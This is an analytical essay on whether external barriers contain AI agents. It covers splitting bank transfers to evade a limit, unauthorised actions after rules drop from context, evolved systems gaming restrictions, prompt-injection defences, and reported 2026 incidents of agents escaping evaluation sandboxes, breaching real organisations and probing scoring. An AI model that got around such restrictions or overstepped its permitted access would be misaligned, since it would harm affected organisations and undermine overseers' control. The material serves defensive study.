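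In two of the accidents, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within a few seconds. The software missed the change because it was still setting up the machine, so the beam did not match the equipment in its path. AECL told hospitals to disable the key that operators used to go back and edit an entry. This made such edits much harder, but overdoses could still happen in other ways. Nine months later, a different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped a check on the turntable's position when the counter was at zero.

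The clearest evidence for hardware interlocks comes from the older Therac-20. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist found that its software contained the same editing error as the Therac-25's. The error had blown fuses and interrupted treatments, but the protective circuits had kept the beam from harming anyone. AECL eventually added hardware to the Therac-25 that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

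This evidence comes from comparing two models rather than from an experiment, and only eleven Therac-25 machines were in use. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming one cause. Operators could not interpret the machines' error messages, and AECL was too confident in its product when it responded to early reports. Hardware can fail too, and AECL at first suspected a faulty switch. Still, the software error that was fatal on the Therac-25 was only a nuisance on the other model, which had the independent hardware protection that the Therac-25 lacked.

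The Therac-25 case supports putting a barrier outside the AI agent's program, even if the agent has no reason to evade it. The Therac-25's software had no goal that an overdose would serve, yet two unrelated errors were enough to cause overdoses despite its checks.

### Why people give up, and whether an AI agent would

None of these studies involved AI, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. That inference depends on why so many people who met a barrier did not switch, and on whether an agent would have the same reasons.

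Switching to another target takes effort. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a paper from the European Crime Prevention Network, points out that much crime happens in a few convenient places, such as industrial areas that empty after closing time, and expects many offenders to give up when they lose an easy target. A car thief has to walk to another street and risk being seen, whereas an AI agent can often try again in seconds for a small fraction of a penny. The effort of switching is therefore a weak deterrent for agents, although an operator can partly restore its effect by limiting how many actions an agent may take or how long it may run.

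Many of the acts in these studies were also impulsive. A teenager who wants a joyride tonight may not want one tomorrow, a drunk driver is sober by the next day, and a suicidal crisis often passes. Delaying such people may therefore prevent the outcome altogether. But an AI agent's assigned task stays the same until the agent finishes it, abandons it or reaches a set limit, so delay helps mainly if a person uses the time to intervene, as Luuk's gates require.

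Habits and personal limits also matter. Gunnell and colleagues concluded that the effect of removing a method depends on whether the person finds the alternatives acceptable. Something similar could hold for an AI model, because training makes some approaches more likely than others and can lead a model to stop and report that it is blocked. But a firm that counts on this trained restraint is no longer relying on the physical barrier alone.

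People also know little about the alternatives to a blocked action. The burglar in the earlier example avoids a whole neighbourhood because he cannot tell which houses have new locks. A language model's training data includes a great deal about how systems fail, and an agent can often find out which actions are blocked by trying them. It may still lack local facts, such as which employee approves invoices, and a firm can withhold some of these. Many barriers also work on people partly because they fear punishment, which does not deter an agent.

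The evidence from people probably makes partial barriers look safer than they would be against a persistent agent that has a reason to get past them. Such an agent is more like a professional car thief than a joyrider, and professional theft seems to have grown in Britain while steering locks spread. The figure of 0.11 from the gas statistics is no reassurance about an agent that can try every remaining route in an afternoon. The Therac-20 is a closer comparison for an agent that only makes mistakes, and in that case a single independent barrier stopped at least one serious error.

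Coverage and timing matter more for the persistent agent. If the purchasing firm puts its payment gate on new bank accounts and leaves the old ones for later, as Britain did with cars, the agent may be able to find the ungated accounts within minutes by checking them all. West Germany's approach is a better model because it covered nearly all cars within a year, although thieves there may have switched to mopeds.

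## Experiments with learning systems whose actions were restricted

The behaviour of car thieves and drink-drivers is only indirect evidence of how an AI agent would respond to a blocked action. With a learning system, researchers can remove an action, keep the goal the same and record what the system does next, though some of the earliest examples were accidental.

### Robots with disabled parts

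Digital evolution searches for designs or control programs by imitating animal breeding. A computer generates many candidates, scores them, and makes slightly altered copies of the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) contains 32 stories about searches whose results surprised the people who ran them.

One team used such a search to find different ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. The arm could push the box, grasp it and throw it into a basket. The team then disabled the gripper so that it could no longer open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push. But the search found movements that forced the fingers open against the box, so the arm could again hold it firmly and move it to many positions. The team had removed the gripper's ability to open itself, but the fingers could still move when something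 else pushed them.

Another team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how long each foot spent on the ground, including zero time for all six. The team thought walking that way was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The limit failed because the team had defined it only in terms of feet. Russell's imagined coffee robot gets around its prohibition in much the same way.

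In 1996, a mistake in a simulator switched off the main motor that turned a robot arm towards distant targets. The arm still reached them by swinging its elbow so that the whole robot turned, but finding a way to reach them took five times as long as it had with the motor working.

The collection also contains real examples of the nearest unblocked strategy. Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some evolved into towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures evolved a long pole for a body and raised its foot by toppling over.

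Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested every mutant in isolation and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Organisms then evolved that stopped replicating during the test. He made the test more realistic, but some fast replicators still passed by chance. He succeeded when he tracked replication in the organisms' normal environment and eliminated any that would have outpaced its ancestors. This restriction held because every way of replicating faster had to show up in that measurement.

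Lehman and his co-organisers asked researchers for surprising stories and chose from 90 submissions. A team whose disabled gripper stayed shut would have had no surprise to report, so the collection does not show how often a search gets round a restriction. These searches could also try huge numbers of candidates, mostly in simulation, where a failed attempt has almost no consequences. A language-model agent usually gets far fewer attempts at a task, but it starts with much more knowledge.

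### Agents that lose a tool in the middle of a task

*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten language models adapt when a tool disappears. The agent has to find something that matches a user's preferences, such as a hotel or a restaurant. Some tools carry out one step of the task, and others combine several steps in a single call. Each tool has a randomly assigned price, and the agent has to finish as cheaply as possible.

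In some runs, the environment announced partway through that certain tools were no longer available or that the user's preferences had changed. In others, it removed some of the combined tools or changed the prices without notice. The goal remained reachable in every run.

On five-step tasks without disruptions, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence of calls 95.5% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.7%. Announced bans lowered both figures by only about 5 to 10 percentage points, even though a ban changed the cheapest sequence more than any other disruption did. Unannounced price changes lowered GPT-5's figure by about 20 points and Gemini's by almost 40. Qian and colleagues suggest that price changes are harder because the agent has to notice them before it can make a new plan. An error message from a blocked call may therefore help an agent find another route.

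A firm could block actions silently, but then the people who rely on the agent would not know why their requests had failed. Silent blocking is also unreliable. When the experimenters removed combined tools without notice, the effect on performance was inconsistent, apparently because having fewer options made the cheapest sequence easier to find.

CostBench's main measure also understates how well agents get past a missing tool, because any working route gets an agent around a block, but the measure counts every route except the cheapest as a failure. On undisturbed eight-step tasks, the open model Qwen3-14B found the cheapest sequence only 1.6% of the time but completed 88.7% of the tasks.

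These agents had harmless goals and full permission to use the remaining tools. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can find a permitted way to reach their goals, not whether they would use a forbidden one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably replan better.

### A transfer limit that was only stated

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested agents that had to follow a simulated bank's policy, which limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. They ran 1,500 tests on two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, under three conditions. In the first, the model had no tools and could only reply in text. In the "Soft World" it could make transfers, and the bank recorded violations but let them go through. In the "Hard World"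 the bank blocked prohibited transfers.

With tools, Llama attempted or completed a prohibited transfer in 63% of ordinary requests. The rate rose to 85% when the request described the transfer as something like an internal adjustment. Mistral's rates were 0% and 76%. Without tools, Llama's replies never broke the policy. According to the paper's abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but the paper's results show that up to 18% of Mistral's replies broke the policy in some categories.

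One request was for a transfer of $2,000. Without tools, the model refused. In the Soft World, the agent transferred the full amount in parts, each within the limit. In the Hard World, it tried to transfer the full amount at once, and the bank blocked the transfer.

The Soft World had no barrier, so this example does not show an agent evading one. The agent was instructed not to send all $2,000 in one transfer, but it could have done so. It followed the numerical limit but broke the rule against splitting. The experiment shows that an agent can substitute one action for another when a rule is stated but not enforced. The paper mentions several instances of splitting but gives no rate.

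The experiment by Yu and colleagues also provides little evidence about what agents do after an enforced block. The agent received identical observations in both worlds, so a blocked agent may never have learned that its transfer had failed, in which case it would have had no reason to look for another route.

For requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of 100 runs and completed one in 41%. Yu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that blocks can make a badly behaved model look safe. The same numbers would result if the block always worked and didn't change the model's disposition. If 50 runs had the block and 50 did not, and the model attempted violations equally often in both, exactly half of the attempts would succeed. A firm should still want to know about the blocked attempts, because they show what would happen if the block failed.

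### Rules that drop out of an agent's memory

A stated rule can also be lost during a long task. An agent keeps a written history of its task, which can eventually exceed the amount of text the model can take in. The surrounding program then replaces the history with a summary, which may include the agent's completed and remaining work but leave out the rule.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, gave five models ordinary office and technical tasks in a simulated environment. In some runs they left the limits on the agent's actions out of the summary to test how this affected its behaviour. They also varied whether the agent had access to an action its operator had not authorised. Every task could be completed using only permitted actions.

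The main experiment consisted of 1,200 runs across six kinds of task, with 300 runs for each combination in the table. Each percentage is the share of runs in which the agent carried out an unauthorised action that had a real effect in the simulation.

| What the agent could read | No unauthorised action available | Unauthorised action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits present | 0% | 9% |
| Limits left out | 0% | 55% |

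Urgent deadlines made only a small difference overall. Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of urgent task, with an unauthorised action available and no limits in place. The agents carried out the action in 62% of 250 runs, with rates from 30% to 92% depending on the model. When the researchers repeated the tasks with the limits restored, no agent carried out the unauthorised action.

In one task, the agent was supposed to prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software, then wait for a manager's approval. The summary mentioned the earlier version but omitted the need for approval, and the agent restored it without asking in every run. The agent could no longer read the rule, so this is hard to call defiance. Summarising alone did not cause the violations. On four of the tasks that had produced many violations, summaries that kept the limits led to no violations in 100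 runs, while summaries without them led to violations in 87% of runs.

These results support restrictions outside the model's text, because removing the unauthorised action worked whether or not the agent could read the rule. But the zero results are partly a matter of definition, since an agent cannot take an unauthorised action if none is available. The experimenters also knew every action in their simulation, whereas a firm has to find out which of its tools can cause the effect it wants to prevent.

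Agents that could read the limits still broke them in 28 of 300 runs in the main experiment, but never in the later one. The experiments also do not show how often summaries omit limits in practice, because Ying and colleagues left the limits out on purpose.

### Training an agent to keep to the rules

Developers can instead try to train the restraint into the model. Reinforcement learning often rewards an agent only for the final result, which gives it no reason to avoid harmful steps along the way. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) added a small program that checks each action against fixed rules during training. The agent loses reward for a prohibited action and gains some for a required one, such as checking a condition before acting.

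One experiment compared two kinds of training on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Destructive commands were prohibited. Over five training runs of a small model, agents that learned from results alone averaged 3.71 violations per task attempt, while agents that also received penalties averaged 0.66. The penalised agents also carried out about three times as many productive actions, so they had not simply become passive.

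Both groups solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so the test provides little evidence about capable agents. Li and Shi also ran simpler tests in system administration and customer service, where agents succeeded much more often. The rules in these tests concerned procedure, such as not repeating a request that somebody had just refused. Agents trained only on results broke the rules in nearly every attempt, while the penalised agents rarely broke them.

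When Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept only the penalty for violations, agents stopped completing tasks, since doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid violations. Li and Shi therefore recommend penalising specific bad actions while keeping success as the main reward.

Even with a good penalty, the agent can still issue destructive commands, and at 0.66 violations per attempt it issues 66 of them in 100 attempts. A shield like the one Alshiekh and colleagues built, by contrast, prevents every violation as long as its description of the environment is correct. A penalty also depends on a program recognising the bad action, so it has no direct effect on harmful actions that the rules do not cover.

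### Separating instructions from data

An attacker can put an instruction in an invoice, email or web page, and an agent that reads it may follow it as if it came from the agent's own firm. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It matters for the argument about incentives because the writer of a false invoice has a reason to make the firm poorer, even though the purchasing agent has no obvious one.

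In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. In practice, external software enforces this restriction. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models, so each of their six designs limits what the agent can do.

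In the most restrictive design, the model can choose only from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service agent, for example, might send a customer a link to her last order or direct her to the password settings. Instructions hidden in the results cannot affect the model, but the agent cannot handle requests that require any other action.

In a more flexible design, the agent commits to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to his boss, the plan is to read the calendar and send one email to the boss's address. Text hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the address, although it can change what the email says.

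Several of the designs give untrusted text to a separate model that has no tools. For example, a system collecting this month's invoices can use one model per file and accept only a yes or no answer to whether the file is an invoice. Malicious text in a file can then do little more than cause the file to be counted as an invoice. In a version with two models, one plans and uses the tools while the other reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software stores the second model's answers under labels, so the first can use an answer without reading it.

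CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes this separation further. A model that sees only the user's request writes a complete program for the task. The program can call tools and send untrusted text to a model without tools for processing. CaMeL also checks each tool call against a policy that restricts where information may go. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include Debenedetti, present CaMeL as an example of their most general design for separating plans from data.

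The purchasing firm could use this approach to pay invoices. The planning model would write a program that reads an invoice and pays the supplier, and nothing in the invoice could make the program send a second payment. But if the program took the supplier's bank details from the invoice, a false invoice could still redirect the payment. The firm would need a policy that allows payments only to accounts it has already checked.

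### What the limits cost in completed tasks

Researchers commonly test these defences on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in settings such as banking and workplace messaging. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the usual measures: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that succeed.

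Progent, a program that checks the name and details of every tool call against rules that can change during a task, did well on all three measures. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives Progent's revised results with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. When nobody was attacking, the agent completed 76.3% of tasks with the rules and 79.4% without them. Under attack, it completed more tasks with the rules (61.3%) than without them (54.0%), presumably because fewer attacks diverted it.

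The three-point loss may be partly noise. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers renamed a tool and found that scores also shifted on tasks that did not depend on the change. The experiment did not show why.

CaMeL's policies reduced task completion much more in tests that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs of the banking tasks, or 37.5%. Randori, a rival system that the paper introduces, completed about twice as many with its own restrictions on. Without policies, CaMeL did about as well as Randori, so the policies seem to have roughly halved its completion rate. On messaging tasks, a third system fell from 15 of 21 to 8 of 21 when its policies were on, and CaMeL completed 7 of 21. These comparisons come from a competitor and cover few tasks, but they suggest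 that the reduction depends heavily on how well a policy fits the work.

A policy can fit better if the system writes a new one for each request. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google that does this. One language model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a policy specifying the allowed sequences of tool calls. Ordinary software checks each of the agent's calls against the policy and returns rejected calls with an explanation.

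Suppose the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent her money last week. A simple list of permitted tools would have to let the agent read past transactions and send money, so it would also let it send any amount to anybody. Sapien's policy can require the agent to read the transactions first, and then allow a payment only to someone who sent money that week and only for the amount that person sent. This requires a record of what has already happened, like the purchasing firm's running total.

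Across four models, agents under Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted ones, at most a few percentage points fewer. To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy would allow any sequence of calls that carried out the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a collection of longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as simple lists of permitted tools did.

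This is a stricter test than trying some hidden instructions and counting how many the model obeys, because it does not rely on the model resisting anything. The argument about routes would lead one to expect the weaker result on Toolathlon, because a longer task needs more permitted actions, and these can combine into more harmful sequences.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a different way to test limits outside the model separately from the model's own good behaviour. The experimenters inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's sequence of actions, as if the model had already followed the attacker's instructions. The limits stopped every attempt to send data out in all four AgentDojo settings. This result covers only the attacks in the benchmark, and an attacker who knew the limits could look for others.

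### What the guarantees leave out

Each of these defences is meant to prevent untrusted text from causing certain tool calls, but many harmful outcomes remain possible. In the calendar example, the design protects the recipient's address, but the email can still contain false information that the boss may act on.

The guarantee also depends on the part of the system that writes the plan or policy. CaMeL's planning model never reads the untrusted text, so an attacker cannot easily use that text to influence it. But if the planning model chose a harmful method, this separation would not help, and the policy check could stop it only if the policy forbade that method. Sapien relies on its policy-writing model being uncompromised and translating the user's request accurately. A vague request produces a broad policy, which may permit harmful calls.

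Tiffany and colleagues do not claim that their system catches harmful or mistaken requests. If the user asks the agent to delete the wrong file, the policy allows the deletion. They note that a compromised agent could leak information through the timing or order of permitted calls, and that an attacker could persuade the agent to stop working. They also assume that every tool behaves as described and that no call can bypass the check. The proof about the purchasing gate depended on much the same conditions.

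The defences are still useful. In the banking tests in *The LLMbda Calculus*, 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack needed a tool call or file that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. Fixing the program in advance defeats all 97, even if nobody recognises the attack. The other 47 need further protection, because the attacker can use steps that the task itself requires.

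### From test results to rates in use

The robot searches show that a learning system can replace a missing action with another one, and the bank experiment shows that a language-model agent can do this to get around a stated limit. Neither shows how often deployed agents do this. Yu and colleagues wrote their requests to put the agent under pressure to break the rule, and they expect violations to be less common in routine use.

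The 62% from *The Missing Boundary* shows how much depends on circumstances. Suppose an agent's summary leaves out a limit in 1 of every 100 tasks, and an unauthorised action is available in a tenth of those. If agents then took it 62% of the time, the overall rate would be

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.00062,

or about 6 violations in 10,000 tasks. If summaries dropped the limit half the time and the action was always available, the rate would be 31%. The experiment supplies only the last number in the calculation. An operator could estimate the other two from records of how its agents work.

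An experimenter could measure displacement, as researchers did for Britain's household gas, by giving the same agents the same task with and without an enforced block. The agents would have to find out that their action had failed and have another route to the prohibited outcome. Comparing how often the outcome occurred in each condition would show how much harm the block prevented and how much merely shifted to another route. CostBench leaves another route open but has no prohibited outcome. The bank experiment has one, but the agent was apparently not told about the block.

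## Restricted AI systems in use: robots, vehicles and software agents

Companies already run robots, driverless cars and software agents under restrictions, and their records show problems that a controlled experiment can miss, such as a misconfigured block. These systems differ in how closely the restricted action matches the outcome it is meant to prevent. A factory robot that stops before a worker comes within reach cannot strike him, but a driverless taxi confined to Phoenix can still hit people there.

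### Industrial robots

A robot arm can strike or crush a worker only if the worker is within its reach while it moves. Keeping workers away from the moving arm therefore blocks every route to this kind of injury. Factories have traditionally done this with a fence and an interlocked gate that stops the arm when opened. The fence leaves a few other routes to injury open. For example, the arm could throw a part over it.

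ISO 10218, the international safety standard for these machines, has a new edition from 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers robot applications and "robot cells" from design and installation to maintenance and disposal, but not military or police uses (ISO, 2025). According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), a company can use scanners or light curtains that detect people, or the robot's own safety functions, instead of putting a fence around the cell.

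A scanner has to detect people early enough for the robot arm to stop before they reach it. Suppose a worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, and the arm takes half a second to stop after the scanner detects him. He covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the scanner must detect him when he is at least that far outside the arm's reach. Worn brakes would increase this distance, as a wet road does for a car.

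A company can also let people and robots touch, but limit the robot's speed and force so that contact does little harm. A robot arm's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so slowing it from 1 metre per second to 0.25 leaves a sixteenth of the energy. ANSI, the American standards body, lists a test for the maximum force of "Class I" robots among the changes in the 2025 edition. IDEC, a safety equipment company, describes these as robots with lower force and speed. Most industrial robots are Class II and must meet stricter requirements.

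A limit on a robot's force prevents injury less reliably than a fence does, because a slow, weak arm can still injure somebody if it is holding a knife. The 2025 edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". In these applications, IDEC reports, the robot and its operators share a safeguarded space for at least part of the work. The new term draws attention to the tool and the task as well as the arm.

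The injury evidence fits this account but is limited. Larry Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. A fence cannot keep everyone out all the time, because someone has to enter the cell to repair the robot. The deaths all came before the 2025 edition, and the study does not compare guarded with unguarded robots, so it cannot show how many injuries the guards prevented. Most industrial robots also repeat a fixed program and do not search for a way past a fence.

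European law will soon apply a similar restriction to machines that learn. The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027 (BAuA, *The new European Machinery Regulation*; Murphy, 2026, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*). It requires manufacturers to design control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy so that these systems do not cause a machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.

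When machine learning provides a safety function, such as detecting a person near a robot's arm, manufacturers also face stricter checks before sale. One option, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), is EU type-examination, in which an independent body examines the design. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that legislators moved machinery to a separate part of the EU's AI Act, so that requirements for AI in machines will come mainly through machinery law. The change took effect on 27 July 2026.

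A robot's movement space is a good thing to restrict because engineers can enforce the limit with a mechanical stop and inspectors can measure it. A "defined task" is harder to enforce because a robot packing a box may make the same movements whether or not somebody's hand is in it.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. Each car may drive only within its "operational design domain", the places and conditions it is approved for. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expanded domain in November 2025 that includes San Diego and Sacramento. Software and maps keep the cars inside the domain, but the cars are physically able to leave it.

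These limits keep the cars off roads that they might handle badly. But a collision requires only steering, accelerating and braking, which a taxi has to do. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and two federal agencies opened investigations. No restriction short of keeping the cars parked can make collisions impossible, so safety within these limits depends on how well the software drives.

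The software appears to drive well. Waymo reports that its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. The implied number of actual crashes is

841 / 0.82 − 841 ≈ 185.

Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, or 55 fewer crashes. That implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. Because 3 is such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exact. Waymo calculates these numbers itself and counts crashes regardless of fault. Its human benchmarks are for surface streets, so they provide little evidence about freeways.

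The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, even though its crash rate per mile was falling. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver should care about the rate, but a regulator who wanted to rule out collisions would have to count every crash.

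### Repairing a car's judgement or removing the road

When its cars behave dangerously in a situation, Waymo can change how they make decisions or stop them from driving in that situation. It has recently done both, and its recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, describe the results.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 Waymo cars, some of which stopped for a school bus and then drove off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid obstructing buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted the behaviour of other vehicles, a car that had correctly stopped could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive off. Police issued 12 citations, but no car hit anyone.

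On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished installing software meant to make its robotaxis stop for school buses. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the software had worked, because most of the incidents under review happened after it was installed. The inquiry had not established why the incidents had continued. The cars were still physically able to pass a stopped school bus, so children's safety depended on the software judging each situation correctly.

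A second fault resembles the missing limits in the experiment by Ying and colleagues. In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. The car had recognised the order to stop, but once the officer was out of sight it moved off without a signal and collided with another vehicle. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November.

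Waymo responded to the risk of floods by restricting where its cars could go. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. Waymo used weather controls and map changes that day to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). With these restrictions, a car doesn't have to judge the water's depth, but somebody has to predict where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

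Closed freeway lanes led to a longer series of restrictions. In the spring, Waymo's cars drove into construction zones because they either failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The table combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later events reported by Tiền Phong and Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

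| Date in 2026 | What Waymo did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Limited freeway driving after six entries into construction zones in Phoenix, until it had improved the response to closures | Seven cars entered closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May |
| May and June | Stopped freeway trips and changed the software | Trips resumed on 25 June, and cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November |
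| 6 November | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving to avoid closed lanes | Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November |
| 10–11 November | Began withdrawing cars from freeways again | At the end of the month, cars were still off freeways and Waymo had no permanent fix |

On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every California freeway, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. Nobody was hurt in the eleven autumn incidents. According to CBS News, the department acted because the incidents had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states.

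The restriction of 6 November could work only if Waymo knew where closures would be. Road agencies plan some closures in advance, but police can create others on the spot. In one of the incidents behind the ban, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic to form a rolling roadblock. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, so keeping cars off freeways does not depend on predicting closures.

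The restriction also moves trips to surface streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians. If those trips cause more collisions than the freeway trips would have, the restriction moves some of the harm instead of preventing it. The ban protects road crews either way, but the DMV justified it by citing a danger to public safety. To judge its effect on public safety, the department would need to compare injuries per trip on both kinds of road.

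California's new rules for driverless vehicles also let officials create temporary restrictions. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, driverless cars must stay out of a designated area during a public safety incident, or leave it if they are already inside. This covers some emergencies that no map could show in advance. Officials still depend on the company's software to keep the cars out, and the company risks restrictions on its permit if that fails.

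### A drone maker that removed its block

The Chinese manufacturer DJI introduced a geofencing system for its drones in 2013, five years before a drone closed Gatwick and some people wanted technology to keep drones away from airports. The system compared a drone's satellite position with a map of restricted zones and stopped the drone from flying into them. The restricted action, flying into a zone around an airport, is closely tied to the outcome, a collision, because a drone has to be near an aircraft to hit it. But the system covered only DJI's drones, so it did not stop anyone flying another make.

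On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced the flight blocks on its drones in the United States with warnings. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that the affected areas included airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires. An operator who flies towards one now gets an alert in the app and can keep flying. DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier.

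DJI (2025) explains that there were few rules about drones in 2013, and that the company wanted to stop owners from flying into restricted airspace by accident. Aviation authorities have since drawn up their own maps and enforce their own rules. Drones also now broadcast their identity and location under a system called Remote ID, which makes offenders easier to find. DJI therefore thinks the operator should bear final responsibility, as regulators intend.

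These reasons apply only if the operator is a person who can understand a warning and fear a fine. Someone who does not know that an airport is nearby may need only the warning. The block also stopped people who knew and wanted to fly anyway. DJI now relies on the authorities to catch those people, which may happen only after a collision. DJI's announcement does not say how many flights the blocks had prevented, so we cannot use it to estimate how much the change reduced safety.

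According to Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports*, the Federal Aviation Administration does not require manufacturers to lock drones out of restricted airspace, so DJI was free to remove its block. It needed only an update to the flight app to do so.

### Three failures with software agents

Restrictions on a software agent usually limit where it may connect or what it may change. In three sets of incidents in 2026, agents reached systems outside the boundaries that developers had meant to set.

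In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI investigated and concluded that these agents were probably responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations meant to stay within test environments. It said it had misconfigured the evaluations.

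OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got past a restriction on its network access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it stopped the run.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face breach and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation was scored. The purchasing agent that splits a payment to buy a pump has the same kind of incentive.

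### Missing barriers and barriers with gaps

In Anthropic's account, the restriction was missing or misconfigured. The evaluations needed a boundary between the test and the outside world, but it was not where the evaluators thought it was. The account therefore provides little evidence about whether a correctly configured boundary would have held. Similarly, the offences of the Australian drivers who had no interlock installed did not show that an interlock could be beaten.

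Other restrictions work as built but still allow harm. A Waymo car, for example, can stay inside its approved area and still hit a child. OpenAI's network restriction in September seems closer to this group than to Anthropic's case, because a block was in place but did not close every way of contacting an outside service. An error in the block could have had the same result, so this classification is tentative. The Hugging Face breach is also hard to place, because an isolation system can fail if a setting is wrong or if its designers overlooked a route.

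Missing barriers and barriers with gaps need different remedies. Before an evaluation, staff can check for a missing barrier by attempting a forbidden connection and seeing whether it fails. This check can miss a gap, because the connection they try may be the one the barrier was built to stop. To find a gap, staff have to look for other routes to the forbidden outcome, and the estimate from the purchasing firm's testers shows how hard it is to know whether they have found them all.

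Both kinds leave the model's own restraint as the last protection. If a test environment is accidentally open to the internet, a model can still avoid doing harm by recognising that a system belongs to a real company and stopping, but the models in these incidents did not stop in time.

### Why incident reports give no rate

Incident reports cannot show how often restrictions fail. The rate one would want is

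failure rate = attempts that got past the restriction / all attempts to do what it forbids.

Incident reports don't show what share of attempts breach a restriction, because nobody publishes a report when a connection fails as intended. Three breaches in 10 attempts and three in 10 million would lead to the same disclosures. Some breaches may also go unnoticed, so even the number of breaches is uncertain.

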